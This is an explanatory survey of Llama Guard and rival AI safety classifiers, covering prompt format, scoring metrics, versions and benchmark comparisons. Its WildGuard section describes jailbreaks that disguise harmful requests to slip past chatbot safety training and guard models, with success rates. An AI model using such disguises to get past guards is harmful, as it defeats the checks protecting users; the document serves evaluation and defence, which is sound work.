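# Llama Guard as a baseline for AI safety classifiers, and its competitors

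## How Llama Guard works and why researchers compare against it

Llama Guard is a family of language models from Meta that label text as safe or unsafe. Developers run it alongside a chatbot to check the user's message, the chatbot's answer, or both. Guard models like this are also known as guardrail models or safety classifiers. Meta released the first version in December 2023 with open weights, meaning anyone can download and run the model. Since then, most papers that introduce a rival guard model have used some version of Llama Guard as a baseline, an existing system to compare the new one against.

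Prompt classification means judging the user's message, and response classification means judging the chatbot's answer. A filter on prompts stops a harmful request before the chatbot writes anything, but it also blocks requests that the chatbot would have handled safely. A filter on answers acts only when the answer itself is harmful. NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*, which reproduces Meta's model card for Llama Guard 4 (the fact sheet published with the model), reports that in some of Meta's internal tests, filtering prompts reduced safety violations more than filtering answers did, but also increased refusals more.

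### One call, step by step

Llama Guard takes in text and writes text, like any other language model. The layout of the input turns it into a classifier. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, the paper that introduced the model, describe four parts:

1. The task: whether to check the user's messages or the chatbot's.
2. The safety policy: a numbered list of harm categories, with or without a description of what each one forbids.
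3. The conversation, which may be a single message or many turns.
4. The output format: "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if unsafe, the codes of the violated categories on the second.

In one of their examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and a chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The correct output is "safe" when the task is to check the user, and "unsafe", followed by the code for criminal planning, when the task is to check the chatbot. According to Meta's developer documentation, *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, developers must leave the chatbot's answer out of the conversation when checking a prompt. When checking an answer, they must include the prompt, because the same answer can be harmless after one question and harmful after another.

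The policy is ordinary text in the input, so a developer can delete or reword a category, or replace the whole list, without retraining the model.

Llama Guard can give a numerical score as well as a one-word verdict. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every token it could write next. "Safe" and "unsafe" are both single tokens in Llama Guard's vocabulary, so the probability of "unsafe" as the first token works as a score between 0 and 1. The developer picks a threshold above which the message counts as unsafe. A developer who worries most about missed harm can set it low. If the policy in the input contains only one category, the same probability works as a score for that category alone.

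### How researchers score a guard model

Suppose 1,000 messages come in and 100 of them are unsafe. The guard model flags 50, and 40 of those 50 are unsafe.

- Precision is the share of flagged messages that are unsafe: 40 of 50, or 80%.
- Recall is the share of unsafe messages that the guard flags: 40 of 100, or 40%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 53%.
- The false positive rate is the share of safe messages that the guard wrongly flags: 10 of 900, or 1.1%.

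Accuracy would overstate this guard's performance. It labels 930 of the 1,000 messages correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would label 900 correctly. F1 doesn't count safe messages that are correctly left unflagged, and because it is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, it stays close to the lower of the two.

F1 also has a weakness, since it depends on the share of test messages that are unsafe. If the same guard, with the same recall and false positive rate, is given 1,000 messages of which only 10 are unsafe, it flags 4 messages correctly and about 11 wrongly. Its precision falls to 27% and its F1 to 32%.

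All four measures also depend on the threshold, so researchers often report the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC. They plot precision against recall at every threshold and measure the area under the curve. A value of 1 means that every unsafe message scored higher than every safe one. In the example, random scores would give about 0.10, because that is the share of messages that are unsafe.

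### Training and the 2023 results

The first Llama Guard is Llama 2 7B, a general language model with 7 billion parameters, given a short round of extra training. Inan and colleagues took only the opening user message from each of a set of conversations that Anthropic had released for research on harmlessness. They had an internal Llama model write new answers, some complying and some refusing. Meta's in-house red team, staff who specialise in provoking bad behaviour from models, then labelled every message and answer as safe or unsafe and assigned a category. The researchers randomly split the resulting 13,997 prompt-response pairs, using three quarters for training and one quarter for testing.

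The policy had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and a catch-all for other criminal planning. The data were spread unevenly across them, with 3,915 prompts in the catch-all and only 89 in self-harm.

A model trained on one fixed policy might memorize it and ignore the policy text in its input. To prevent this, Inan and colleagues altered the training examples. In some, they removed random categories that the message did not violate and kept the label. In others, they removed every category that the message did violate and changed the label to "safe". For example, a request for help with a burglary is labeled safe if the policy in the input no longer forbids it. They also shuffled the category numbers so that no number always stood for the same harm.

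Meta's researchers compared Llama Guard with two moderation services, OpenAI's Moderation API and the Perspective API, on the held-out part of Meta's data and on two public datasets. OpenAI's moderation dataset has 1,680 prompts labelled under OpenAI's categories. ToxicChat has about 10,000 samples from real conversations between users and chatbots. The researchers measured performance by area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC).

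| Test set | Llama Guard | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompts | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| Meta's responses | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
| OpenAI moderation set | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

Llama Guard's lead is large on Meta's data and small on ToxicChat, while OpenAI's tool is slightly ahead on OpenAI's data. Much of this pattern comes from policy mismatch, which means testing a guard model on data labelled under a safety policy different from its own. The most extreme example is weapons. Llama Guard scored 0.798 on Meta's weapons prompts and OpenAI's tool scored 0.035, but OpenAI's tool had no weapons category and was never meant to catch them.

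Inan and colleagues discuss the problem at some length and do not pretend to have solved it. Matching up the categories of two policies by hand leaves gaps and calls for subjective decisions. Even a perfect match would not be enough, because two policies can both have a category for violence and still draw the line in different places. Their workaround for the commercial tools was to take the highest score that a tool gave in any category,

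ŷ = max(ŷ₁, ŷ₂, …, ŷₙ),

and to ignore whether the category was the right one. For Llama Guard they put the target policy into the input. On OpenAI's set the model scored 0.837 with Meta's policy, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories, and 0.872 when the input also held two to four examples per category. That last figure beats OpenAI's tool on OpenAI's data. Still, the new policy text by itself bought only one point.

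Retraining can do much more. The clearest example is in the version 2 model card, reproduced on *Meta-Llama-Guard-2-8B-GGUF*, a third-party download page. Meta tested version 2 on BeaverTails, a public dataset with a lower threshold for unsafe content than Meta's policy. Version 2 got an F1 of 0.736, while MD-Judge, a rival guard model trained partly on BeaverTails, got 0.849. Meta then trained version 2 on BeaverTails too, which closed the gap on this test by raising its F1 to 0.852. Its false positive rate also rose, from 5.9% to 10.1%, close to MD-Judge's 9.8%.

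### Versions 2, 3 and 4

| Version | Released | Base model | Size | Categories | Languages | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | December 2023 | Llama 2 | 7B | 6 | English | no |
| 2 | 2024 | Llama 3 | 8B | 11 | English | no |
| 3 | 2024 | Llama 3.1 | 8B (also 1B and 11B-Vision) | 14 | 8 | 11B-Vision only |
| 4 | April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | 12B | 14 | 8 | yes, several at once |

In version 2, Meta replaced its own categories with a list from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops standard tests for AI. Meta left out two of the consortium's 13 categories, elections and defamation, reasoning that a classifier cannot judge them without up-to-date facts. It also extended its method of changing the policy during training by having Llama 2 70B write alternative policies that would flip the correct labels of existing examples.

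Version 3 added the two missing categories, plus one for abuse of code interpreters, which let a chatbot run programs. It also added support for seven languages besides English: French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. An earlier edition of Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists three sizes, including a smallest one for phones and similar devices and a largest one that also accepts images.

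Meta built Llama Guard 4 by cutting down Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model. Each expert layer in Scout has one shared block that handles every token, sixteen specialised blocks, and a router that sends each token to some of the specialised blocks. Meta removed the specialised blocks and the router, then trained the remaining model on safety data without any further general training. The result replaces both the text and the image model of version 3. Meta reports that F1 on English text rose by 8 points over version 3, while F1 in the other seven languages did not change and recall in those languages fell by 2 points.

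Meta seems not to have released a successor to Llama Guard 4. Its documentation still listed version 4 as the latest safeguard model in March 2026, and researchers who used Llama Guard as a baseline in October and November 2026 used version 3 or 4.

### Meta's scores on Meta's tests

Llama Guard's scores depend heavily on the test set, even in Meta's own evaluations. Meta's model card for version 3, *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, reports an F1 of 93.9% on English responses, with a recall of 93% and a false positive rate of 4%. The version 4 card reports an English F1 of 61% for the newer model on a later in-house test set, 8 points higher than version 3. This implies that version 3 scored about 53% on that set, with a recall of 65% and a false positive rate of 14%.

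The same thing happened, less dramatically, each time Meta changed its test set.

| Model | On its own test set | On the next version's test set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | AUPRC 0.945 (prompts), 0.953 (responses) | AUPRC 0.854, F1 0.665 |
| Llama Guard 2 | F1 0.915 | F1 0.877 |
| Llama Guard 3 | F1 0.939 | F1 about 0.53 |

Meta explains version 1's result in a footnote. The new test set covered 11 categories, but the model had trained on six, so there was a policy mismatch between two of Meta's own products. The image model fared no better than the text models. Meta's card for it, *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision*, reports F1 scores from 0.698 for child exploitation to 0.995 for indiscriminate weapons, but the version 4 card implies an F1 of about 30% on prompts with a single image.

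Version 3's fall to 53% is harder to explain because Meta has not described the later test set. Part of the fall must come from averaging, since the version 4 card weights each of 13 categories equally, so a rare and difficult category counts as much as a common and easy one. According to the version 2 card, that model missed 4% of unsafe responses about violent crime and 28% of those about self-harm. Yet version 2's unweighted average miss rate across all categories was only about 18%, while version 3's implied miss rate on the later set is 35%. A smaller share of unsafe items could lower F1 but would not change recall, so the later set is presumably also harder.

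An F1 of 0.94 from Meta's model card can't be fairly compared with a competitor's 0.85 from another paper unless both models were tested on the same items.

### Why it became the usual baseline

In late 2023, a researcher with a new guard model had little to compare it with. The well-known moderation tools were online services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, which applied fixed policies and did not distinguish between what a user asks and what a chatbot answers. Inan and colleagues gave these shortcomings as their reasons for building Llama Guard, and the same shortcomings largely explain why it became a baseline. Its weights are open, so anyone can rerun the same model years later, whereas a company can change an online service at any time. Its separate prompt and response tasks match the two kinds of test that most papers report. Researchers can also edit its policy to use their own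 categories, which makes the comparison at least somewhat fairer.

Llama Guard was also early, and Inan and colleagues hoped it would serve as a "strong baseline". Aegis, WildGuard, ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian all came later, and their developers tested them against it. By then, a paper without Llama Guard in its results would have looked incomplete.

Meta has moved away from such comparisons. On the version 2 card, it compared its model with GPT-4 and services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. On the version 3 card, it compared it only with GPT-4, and on the version 4 card, with no competitor. Meta says on the version 4 card that a direct comparison isn't possible because competing models are "typically not aligned with the specific safety policy" behind Llama Guard. This is a good argument, but it applied equally in 2024, when Meta acknowledged the problem on the version 2 card and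 still published F1 scores of 0.915 for its own model and 0.347 for OpenAI's tool on Meta's test set.

Other researchers still use Llama Guard as a baseline. *CompanionSafe* (2026), an October paper on companion chatbots, handles the policy problem more carefully than most, inserting its own 13-category policy into Llama Guard 3's input before testing the model on 857 labelled examples. It also uses Llama Guard 3 as the base model for its own guard. *AdaGuard* (2026), from the same month, includes Llama Guard 3 among the baselines for a guard model that follows user-written policies.

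Some of these tests differ greatly from what Meta trained the model to do. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, October 2026) includes Llama Guard 3 among the "widely used" guard models it tests. On ATBench, which consists of logs of AI agents using tools, Llama Guard 3 got an F1 of 7.3%. Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, a guard model from Alibaba's Qwen team, did about as badly, with 8.3%. Llama Guard 3 got 59.5% on PolicyGuardBench and 13.2% on DynaBench, two tests in which the policy changes from case to case. Qwen3Guard got 70.4% on DynaBench, so unfamiliar policies alone do not explain Llama Guard's low score there.

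Papers from November 2026 use Llama Guard 4 in the same way. *EGS* (2026), on chatbots for education, uses it and Qwen3Guard as its two "established guardrails". *Exstill* (2026) ran every model on the same items, each in its own prompt format. On English text, Llama Guard 4 scored 13 to 15 F1 points below a guard model a third of its size, and the gap was wider in other languages. *PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, uses Llama Guard 4 as a baseline for images, where it averaged an F1 of 0.474 on user queries, against 0.741 for the best PGuard model. The Alibaba team tuned PGuard's thresholds on validation data but ran Llama Guard 4 as released, which may explain some of the gap. The paper's main text comparisons include Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and other models, but not Llama Guard.

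## What the makers of rival models reported

Four rivals to Llama Guard appeared in 2024: Aegis from NVIDIA, WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), ShieldGemma from Google and Granite Guardian from IBM. Each came with a paper in which the new model beat Llama Guard. Newer models have since overtaken all four, and the versions of Llama Guard in those papers are old too, so the scores are now mostly of historical interest. But later papers still reuse the four papers' test sets, and often their method of comparison. Most of the wins look real, but several are smaller than they first appear.

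### Aegis and the threshold

NVIDIA made Aegis (April 2024) by fine-tuning the first Llama Guard. In *AEGIS*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) took prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data and had a Mistral language model answer them. Twelve annotators labeled the results using a new safety policy with 13 main risk categories and 9 rarer ones. The researchers then trained Llama Guard on 11,000 of these examples, with NVIDIA's policy in the input instead of Meta's.

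NVIDIA's policy has an unusual extra label, "Needs Caution", for ambiguous messages. Ghosh and colleagues trained a Defensive version of the model, which treats Needs Caution as unsafe, and a Permissive version, which treats it as safe. Each cell below gives AUPRC, then F1.

| Model | NVIDIA's test set | OpenAI moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 0.930 / 0.62 | 0.845 / 0.76 | 0.664 / 0.58 |
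| Aegis Defensive | 0.941 / 0.85 | 0.844 / 0.68 | 0.699 / 0.64 |
| Aegis Permissive | 0.941 / 0.76 | 0.847 / 0.77 | 0.703 / 0.68 |

On NVIDIA's own test set, the Defensive version's F1 is 23 points higher than the original's, but its AUPRC, which measures only ranking, is just 0.011 higher. The original already ranked unsafe messages above safe ones almost as well, but its threshold for flagging them was too high. If nearly everything it flagged was unsafe, its F1 of 0.62 means that it caught only about 45% of the unsafe messages. A developer could probably have closed much of the gap in F1 by lowering the threshold, without any training.

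AUPRC does not separate classifiers well on this test set. Of the 1,199 items, 639 are unsafe and 148 are Needs Caution, so random ranking would score 0.53, or 0.66 if the ambiguous items count as unsafe. Even the Perspective API, with an F1 of only 0.24, has an AUPRC of 0.860. Because the scores fall in such a narrow range, a gain of 0.011 could reflect a somewhat larger improvement than it suggests.

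The pattern reverses on the OpenAI set, where the Defensive version ranks messages as well as the original does but its F1 is 8 points lower, presumably because it flags borderline messages that OpenAI's policy allows. ToxicChat provides the best evidence that the extra training taught the model something, since both versions rank its messages better than the original does.

Ghosh and colleagues also ran the original Llama Guard with a policy that didn't match the data. It used Meta's six categories, but the data was labelled under NVIDIA's policy, which also forbids profanity and harassment, among other things. They gave their own versions NVIDIA's policy.

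### Disguised prompts and refusals

To build WildGuard, Rao, Han and colleagues (*WILDGUARD*, June 2024) fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 86,759 items to classify prompts, classify responses and detect whether the chatbot refused to help.

Their main target was jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request to get it past a chatbot's safety training. The researchers collected disguises from real conversations with chatbots, then applied two to seven of them at a time to plain prompts. They disguised harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, so the model could not simply learn that a strange-looking prompt is a harmful one. These are the F1 scores on the prompts in their test set, WildGuardTest:

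| Model | Plain prompts | Disguised prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 70.5 | 32.6 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 85.6 | 46.1 |
| Aegis Defensive | 82.0 | 74.5 |
| GPT-4 | 93.4 | 81.6 |
| WildGuard | 91.7 | 85.5 |

Llama Guard 2 scores almost 40 points lower when the prompts are disguised. WildGuard has an advantage on this test because the same process produced its training data and the test set. That can't fully explain its performance, because it still scored 77.1 when Rao and colleagues retrained it without the synthetic disguised prompts.

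NVIDIA made Aegis Defensive by training the first Llama Guard on 11,000 more examples, which it did not design with jailbreaks in mind. In the table, the resulting model's F1 on disguised prompts is more than double the original's. Some of Llama Guard's trouble with disguised prompts may therefore come from the threshold again, with the model giving these prompts a raised "unsafe" score that is still too low for them to be flagged.

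Flagging more has a drawback, as another of the paper's experiments showed. Rao and colleagues put several guard models around Tulu 2, a chatbot with little resistance to jailbreaks, and sent it 2,000 disguised harmful prompts and 250 disguised harmless ones.

| Guard | Harmful prompts that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 53.1% | 0.8% |
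| Aegis Defensive | 12.4% | 16.0% |
| WildGuard | 2.4% | 0.4% |

The paper's strongest result is that WildGuard did better than Llama Guard 2 on both measures at once, which moving a threshold cannot achieve. However, the prompts come from a related dataset that uses the same disguises, so the result is weaker evidence about other kinds of jailbreaks.

The gap looks even wider for detecting refusals. On 449 chatbot answers, Llama Guard 2 got a refusal F1 of 64.1, WildGuard 92.8 and GPT-4 98.1. A simple search for typical refusal phrases got 71.0. But Meta never trained Llama Guard to detect refusals, so Rao and colleagues converted its output, counting "unsafe" as compliance and "safe" as a refusal. This gives the wrong label whenever a chatbot helpfully answers a harmless question. In their example, a user asks how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). A correct answer is safe,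 so the conversion counts it as a refusal.

Under this rule, even a perfect detector of harm would get an F1 of only about 65. Of the 449 answers, 178 are refusals. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024), which reused the data, counts 78 harmful answers. (The WildGuard paper swaps the harmful and harmless counts, apparently by mistake.) A perfect detector would call those 78 unsafe and the other 371 safe. The conversion would then count all 371 as refusals, though only 178 are, giving a recall of 100% and a precision of 48%. Llama Guard 2's 64.1 is therefore close to the best possible score, and we can learn almost nothing about the model from it.

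Rao and colleagues recognized the problem and also reported refusal scores for harmful prompts only, where the conversion makes more sense. On those prompts, Llama Guard 2 scored 85.0 and WildGuard scored 93.4. The researchers also warned that policy mismatch may lower other models' scores on their test set.

On older public test sets, the gap was smaller but still clear. WildGuard averaged 86.1 on prompts and 82.4 on responses, compared with 77.0 and 73.0 for Llama Guard 2. It scored lower than Llama Guard 2 on OpenAI's moderation set, 72.1 to 76.1.

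### Where ShieldGemma's 10.8% comes from

ShieldGemma (July 2024) is built on Google's Gemma 2 and comes in sizes of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The model checks a message against one rule at a time and answers "Yes" or "No". The overall score is the highest probability of "Yes" across all the rules.

For *ShieldGemma*, Zeng, Liu, Mullins and colleagues (2024) used language models, chiefly Google's Gemini, to generate 120,000 prompts and prompt-response pairs, and added 14,000 examples from Anthropic's data. They picked 15,000 varied examples, mostly ones that were hard for an earlier Gemma model to classify, and had three people label each one. They trained on 10,500 of these to match the amount of data used for the first Llama Guard. The base models still differ, since Gemma 2 is newer than Llama 2, and ShieldGemma's 9B version is larger than Llama Guard.

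The paper's headline is that ShieldGemma beats Llama Guard by 10.8% in AUPRC on public benchmarks. There are two such benchmarks, OpenAI's moderation set and ToxicChat, and the figure is the difference between two averages:

- ShieldGemma 9B: (0.907 + 0.782) / 2 = 0.8445
- Llama Guard 1: (0.847 + 0.626) / 2 = 0.7365
- Difference: 0.108

ShieldGemma's reported 10.8% lead over Llama Guard is therefore a difference of 10.8 points. Zeng and colleagues did not run Llama Guard but copied its scores from earlier papers. The two AUPRC values are the ones Meta published in 2023. When NVIDIA reran the same model for the Aegis paper, it got 0.845 and 0.664, which average 0.7545. Using those values reduces ShieldGemma's lead to 9.0 points, which is still solid but nearly two points smaller than reported.

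The F1 comparison is weaker. Google reports its own models' F1 at the best possible threshold, which a developer can find only with labelled data. The Llama Guard values it is compared with, 0.758 and 0.616, match those in the WildGuard paper and appear to come from the model's ordinary verdicts. WildGuard outputs only a verdict, so it could not benefit from a better threshold either, but it still scored higher than ShieldGemma 9B on ToxicChat, 0.708 to 0.694.

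Mistral AI's *Shieldstral 1.0*, the 2026 model card for a rival model, gives ShieldGemma 9B an F1 of 62.4 on ToxicChat at a fixed threshold of 0.5, which is 7 points below Google's figure. The choice of threshold may explain the gap, although the two companies may also have worded the policy differently.

### Granite Guardian and the shared training data

IBM built Granite Guardian (December 2024) on its Granite 3.0 models, in sizes of 2 and 8 billion parameters. It checks for the usual harms, jailbreaks, and several faults in chatbots that look up documents before they answer. One of these checks, called groundedness, tests whether the retrieved documents support the answer. Llama Guard doesn't check for this, so the comparison between the two covers only harmful content.

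Padhi and colleagues ran four Llama Guard models on about 11,000 items pooled from public test sets. Their main measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe item scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Unlike AUPRC, AUC does not depend on the share of unsafe items.

| Model | AUC | F1 | Precision | Recall |
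|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 (7B) | 0.824 | 0.659 | 0.861 | 0.533 |
| Llama Guard 2 (8B) | 0.841 | 0.723 | 0.852 | 0.627 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.826 | 0.710 | 0.857 | 0.607 |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 0.796 | 0.656 | 0.765 | 0.575 |
| Granite Guardian (8B) | 0.871 | 0.758 | 0.781 | 0.735 |
| Granite Guardian (2B) | 0.782 | 0.674 | 0.614 | 0.747 |

The 8B model has the highest AUC and F1, but it leads Llama Guard 2 by only 3 to 4 points. It catches more unsafe items than any Llama Guard but raises more false alarms. The 2B model has a lower AUC than every Llama Guard, including one half its size. Its F1 is still higher than that of two Llama Guards because it flags far more items.

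IBM's setup favours a model that flags a broad range of content. An item counted as unsafe if the makers of its dataset had labelled it unsafe for any reason. Padhi and colleagues gave Granite Guardian a single broad definition of harm and left Llama Guard with Meta's list of categories. They also included the WildGuard refusal data, with every compliant answer marked as harmful, even when the question was innocent. All the guard models did badly on that data.

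The results also vary a lot by dataset. Granite Guardian 8B has its biggest lead on NVIDIA's Aegis prompts, where its F1 is 0.874 and the best Llama Guard model's is 0.743. Llama Guard 3 8B scores higher than Granite Guardian on OpenAI's moderation set (0.792 to 0.745), and Llama Guard 2 scores higher at spotting harmful answers in the WildGuard data (0.908 to 0.849).

The Aegis prompts come from Anthropic's harmlessness data, as do thousands of IBM's training examples. Llama Guard, Aegis, WildGuard, ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian all drew on Anthropic's data to different degrees. Some of the test data also traces back to it, including BeaverTails, where Granite Guardian also leads. A good score on these sets may partly reflect familiarity with the style that short questions typed by paid testers tend to share. Padhi and colleagues note that they did not check whether the models they compared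 against had trained on any of the test items. Such overlap would, if anything, have raised Llama Guard's scores, so it cannot explain why Llama Guard lost, but it is a reason to doubt that Llama Guard or Granite Guardian would do as well on new kinds of prompts.

### Rivals of 2025 and 2026

Makers of newer rivals mostly compare their models with Llama Guard 3 or 4, and they report larger leads. They also try to address the threshold problem directly.

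Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the policy. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) explains how the Qwen team found such cases among their 1.19 million training examples. They split the data in half and trained two models on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples. In early experiments, the extra safe examples made a model more permissive about borderline cases, though the report describes the opposite effect in one place. Each pair of models then labelled the other half of the data, and the team labelled an example controversial if the pair disagreed. A developer can treat the label as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode).

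On seven sets of English prompts, the report gives Qwen3Guard 8B an average F1 of 90.0, against 79.4 for Llama Guard 3 and 75.9 for Llama Guard 4. The Qwen team got 90.0 by using whichever mode scored higher on each test set, which a developer could not do without knowing the right answers. With either mode alone, the average is about 86, still about 7 points above Llama Guard 3. On English responses, the choice of mode makes little difference and Qwen3Guard's lead is larger, with an average of 83.9 against 70.7 for Llama Guard 3 and 67.5 for Llama Guard 4.

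An experiment in the same report shows how much strictness can affect F1. A 4B version trained without the controversial label scored 71.1 on ToxicChat. When trained with the label, it scored 66.2 in strict mode and 80.9 in loose mode.

Qwen3Guard 8B had a reported average F1 of 85.1 on Chinese prompts, compared with 44.1 for Llama Guard 4. One of the three test sets is the Qwen team's own collection on politically sensitive topics, a category in Qwen's policy, and Llama Guard 4 scored 18.9 on it. Meta did much the same in 2023 when it tested OpenAI's tool on weapons. Without the political set, Llama Guard 4 averages 56.7 and Qwen3Guard 78.0 in strict mode, so the gap falls from 41 points to 21.

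OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, also from 2025, lets developers write their own policy into the input. It has no fixed policy, and it reasons at length about the one supplied before giving a verdict. *CourtGuard* (2026), a paper on a competing method, uses gpt-oss-safeguard as the main baseline for models that follow an outside policy, a role that Llama Guard might once have filled. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for such policies, includes the 20- and 120-billion-parameter versions of gpt-oss-safeguard.

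NVIDIA no longer builds on Llama Guard. According to NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* (2025), its Nemotron guard is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a general chat model, and covers 23 categories and nine languages. Its input still has the same four parts as Llama Guard's, and its categories still include "Needs Caution." The page reports the model's scores on five test sets but none for Llama Guard. NVIDIA has since released Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety (2026), a smaller model that also handles images.

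Mistral's Shieldstral, which the company announced in August 2026, turns every policy into a yes-or-no question such as "Does this content promote physical violence?" The probability of "yes" is the score. As Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* explains, the same model can then judge prompts, answers, images and refusals, depending on the question. It has only 3 billion parameters, but Calvi, Sooriyarachchi, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, describe a training set of 54.1 million samples. Mistral AI reports these F1 scores on prompts:

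| Model | WildGuardTest | ToxicChat | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral (3B) | 88.1 | 84.1 | 86.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 87.3 | 79.8 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 88.2 | 75.6 | 84.6 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety (4B) | 84.4 | 72.2 | 86.3 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 74.3 | 51.0 | 71.5 |

Mistral averaged Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes, which is fairer than picking the better one. To train Mistral's own model, Calvi and colleagues combined many public safety datasets and worded the training instructions to match how strict each dataset is. They kept all test items out of the training data, but the model still learned how such datasets separate safe from unsafe content. This gives it an advantage over Llama Guard 4, which learned Meta's way of separating them.

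Mistral also tested how well guards adapt to new policies, using 52 narrow kinds of harm. For each one, the guard had to tell matching content from content that was harmful in a closely related way. Gpt-oss-safeguard had the highest F1, at 94.1, ahead of Shieldstral's 91.3. Llama Guard 4's scores ranged from 0.0 on kidnapping to above 90 on hacking. That range probably reflects how Mistral posed the task as much as what the model can recognise. Mistral also classes Llama Guard 4 as a fixed-policy model, although editable policy text was part of Llama Guard's design from the start.

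Llama Guard 4's low scores on the standard test sets are harder to dismiss because the Qwen team and Mistral ran it separately and got almost the same F1 on prompts: 51.3 and 51.0 on ToxicChat, 73.0 and 74.3 on WildGuardTest, and 70.6 and 71.5 on Aegis 2.0. Both companies had a rival model to promote, but if one had tested Llama Guard 4 carelessly or unfairly, its scores would be unlikely to match the other's so closely.

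## Independent rankings of guard models

Researchers with no guard model of their own to launch have also run large comparisons. Llama Guard 3 and 4 finish in the lower half of all four rankings described here. Even neutral researchers must choose test data, however, and every dataset reflects someone's view of what counts as unsafe.

### GuardBench and its leaderboard

The first large comparison was *GuardBench* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2024), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It collected 35 existing safety datasets and added five new ones. Four of these are machine translations of about 31,000 English prompts into German, French, Italian and Spanish. The fifth contains an uncensored language model's 22,000 answers to harmful requests; half of the answers are safe and half are unsafe. *GuardBench* left out any dataset whose labels came from an automatic tool, and gave each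 guard model its maker's own policy.

They measured F1, or recall for the 19 datasets that contain only unsafe items. A guard that flagged everything would get a perfect score on those 19. These are the F1 scores of some of the 13 models on the larger sets:

| Model | English prompts | Same prompts, average of four translations | Answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 0.816 | 0.719 | 0.668 |
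| Llama Guard 2 | 0.828 | 0.738 | 0.787 |
| Aegis Defensive | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.792 |
| MD-Judge | 0.861 | 0.685 | 0.842 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.804 | 0.692 | 0.758 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct with MD-Judge's policy | 0.856 | 0.740 | 0.769 |

Mistral 7B Instruct is a chat model with no special training in moderation, yet on English prompts it scored within about two points of both Llama Guards. Replacing its instructions with MD-Judge's policy text raised its score by five points and put it ahead of both. In Meta's 2023 test, new policy text improved Llama Guard by only one point. Training on a particular policy may make a model less sensitive to the policy text in its input.

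Llama Guard 2 is only slightly better than version 1 on English prompts overall, but the two differ greatly on individual datasets. Version 1 caught 13% of 977 prompts about cyberattacks, and version 2 caught 87%. But version 2's F1 was lower on ToxicChat, where it fell from 0.561 to 0.422, and on ToxiGen, a set of subtly hateful statements, where it fell from 0.784 to 0.673.

GuardBench gained a public leaderboard in 2025. According to IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, Granite Guardian models took six of the top ten places, and the best scored 86%. NVIDIA's two Aegis models scored 82% and 80%, and Llama Guard 3 and 2 scored 78% and 76%. IBM says it trained Granite Guardian only on English data and credits the underlying Granite language model for the good results in other languages. An IBM researcher also said the models did well on benchmarks the team had not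 tried before, but IBM had already used two of GuardBench's datasets, OpenAI's moderation set and BeaverTails, in its own paper.

The leaderboard average weights six scores equally: English prompts, English answers, and the prompts in each of the four translations. Two thirds of the average comes from languages other than English. This helps Llama Guard 3, which officially supports all four of those languages. MD-Judge scores higher than Llama Guard 3 on English prompts (86.1 to 82.5) and English answers (85.9 to 77.4), but ranks two places lower overall.

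### Harsh and colleagues: 79,331 prompts

Llama Guard did much worse in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), which tested 14 models on 79,331 English prompts. The researchers, who work at the AI company Domyn, sorted the prompts into eight categories of harm and ranked the models by recall, arguing that a missed harm is worse than a false alarm.

| Rank | Model | Recall | Precision | F1 |
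|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen3Guard (4B) | 84.0% | 68.8% | 75.6% |
| 2 | Nemotron Safety Guard (8B) | 77.3% | 74.9% | 76.1% |
| 3 | WildGuard (7B) | 73.8% | 72.9% | 73.4% |
| 5 | Granite Guardian (8B) | 68.8% | 76.8% | 72.6% |
| 11 | ShieldGemma (2B) | 45.5% | 82.2% | 58.6% |
| 12 | Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 33.3% | 78.5% | 46.8% |
| 13 | gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 24.9% | 80.7% | 38.0% |

On these figures, Llama Guard 4 misses two-thirds of unsafe prompts. Harsh and colleagues conclude that many widely used guards are dangerously conservative. But Llama Guard 4's recall varies widely with the source of the prompts.

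| Source | Unsafe items | Safe items | Llama Guard 4's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | 31,583 | 35,938 | 22% |
| BeaverTails | 11,553 | 0 | 63% |
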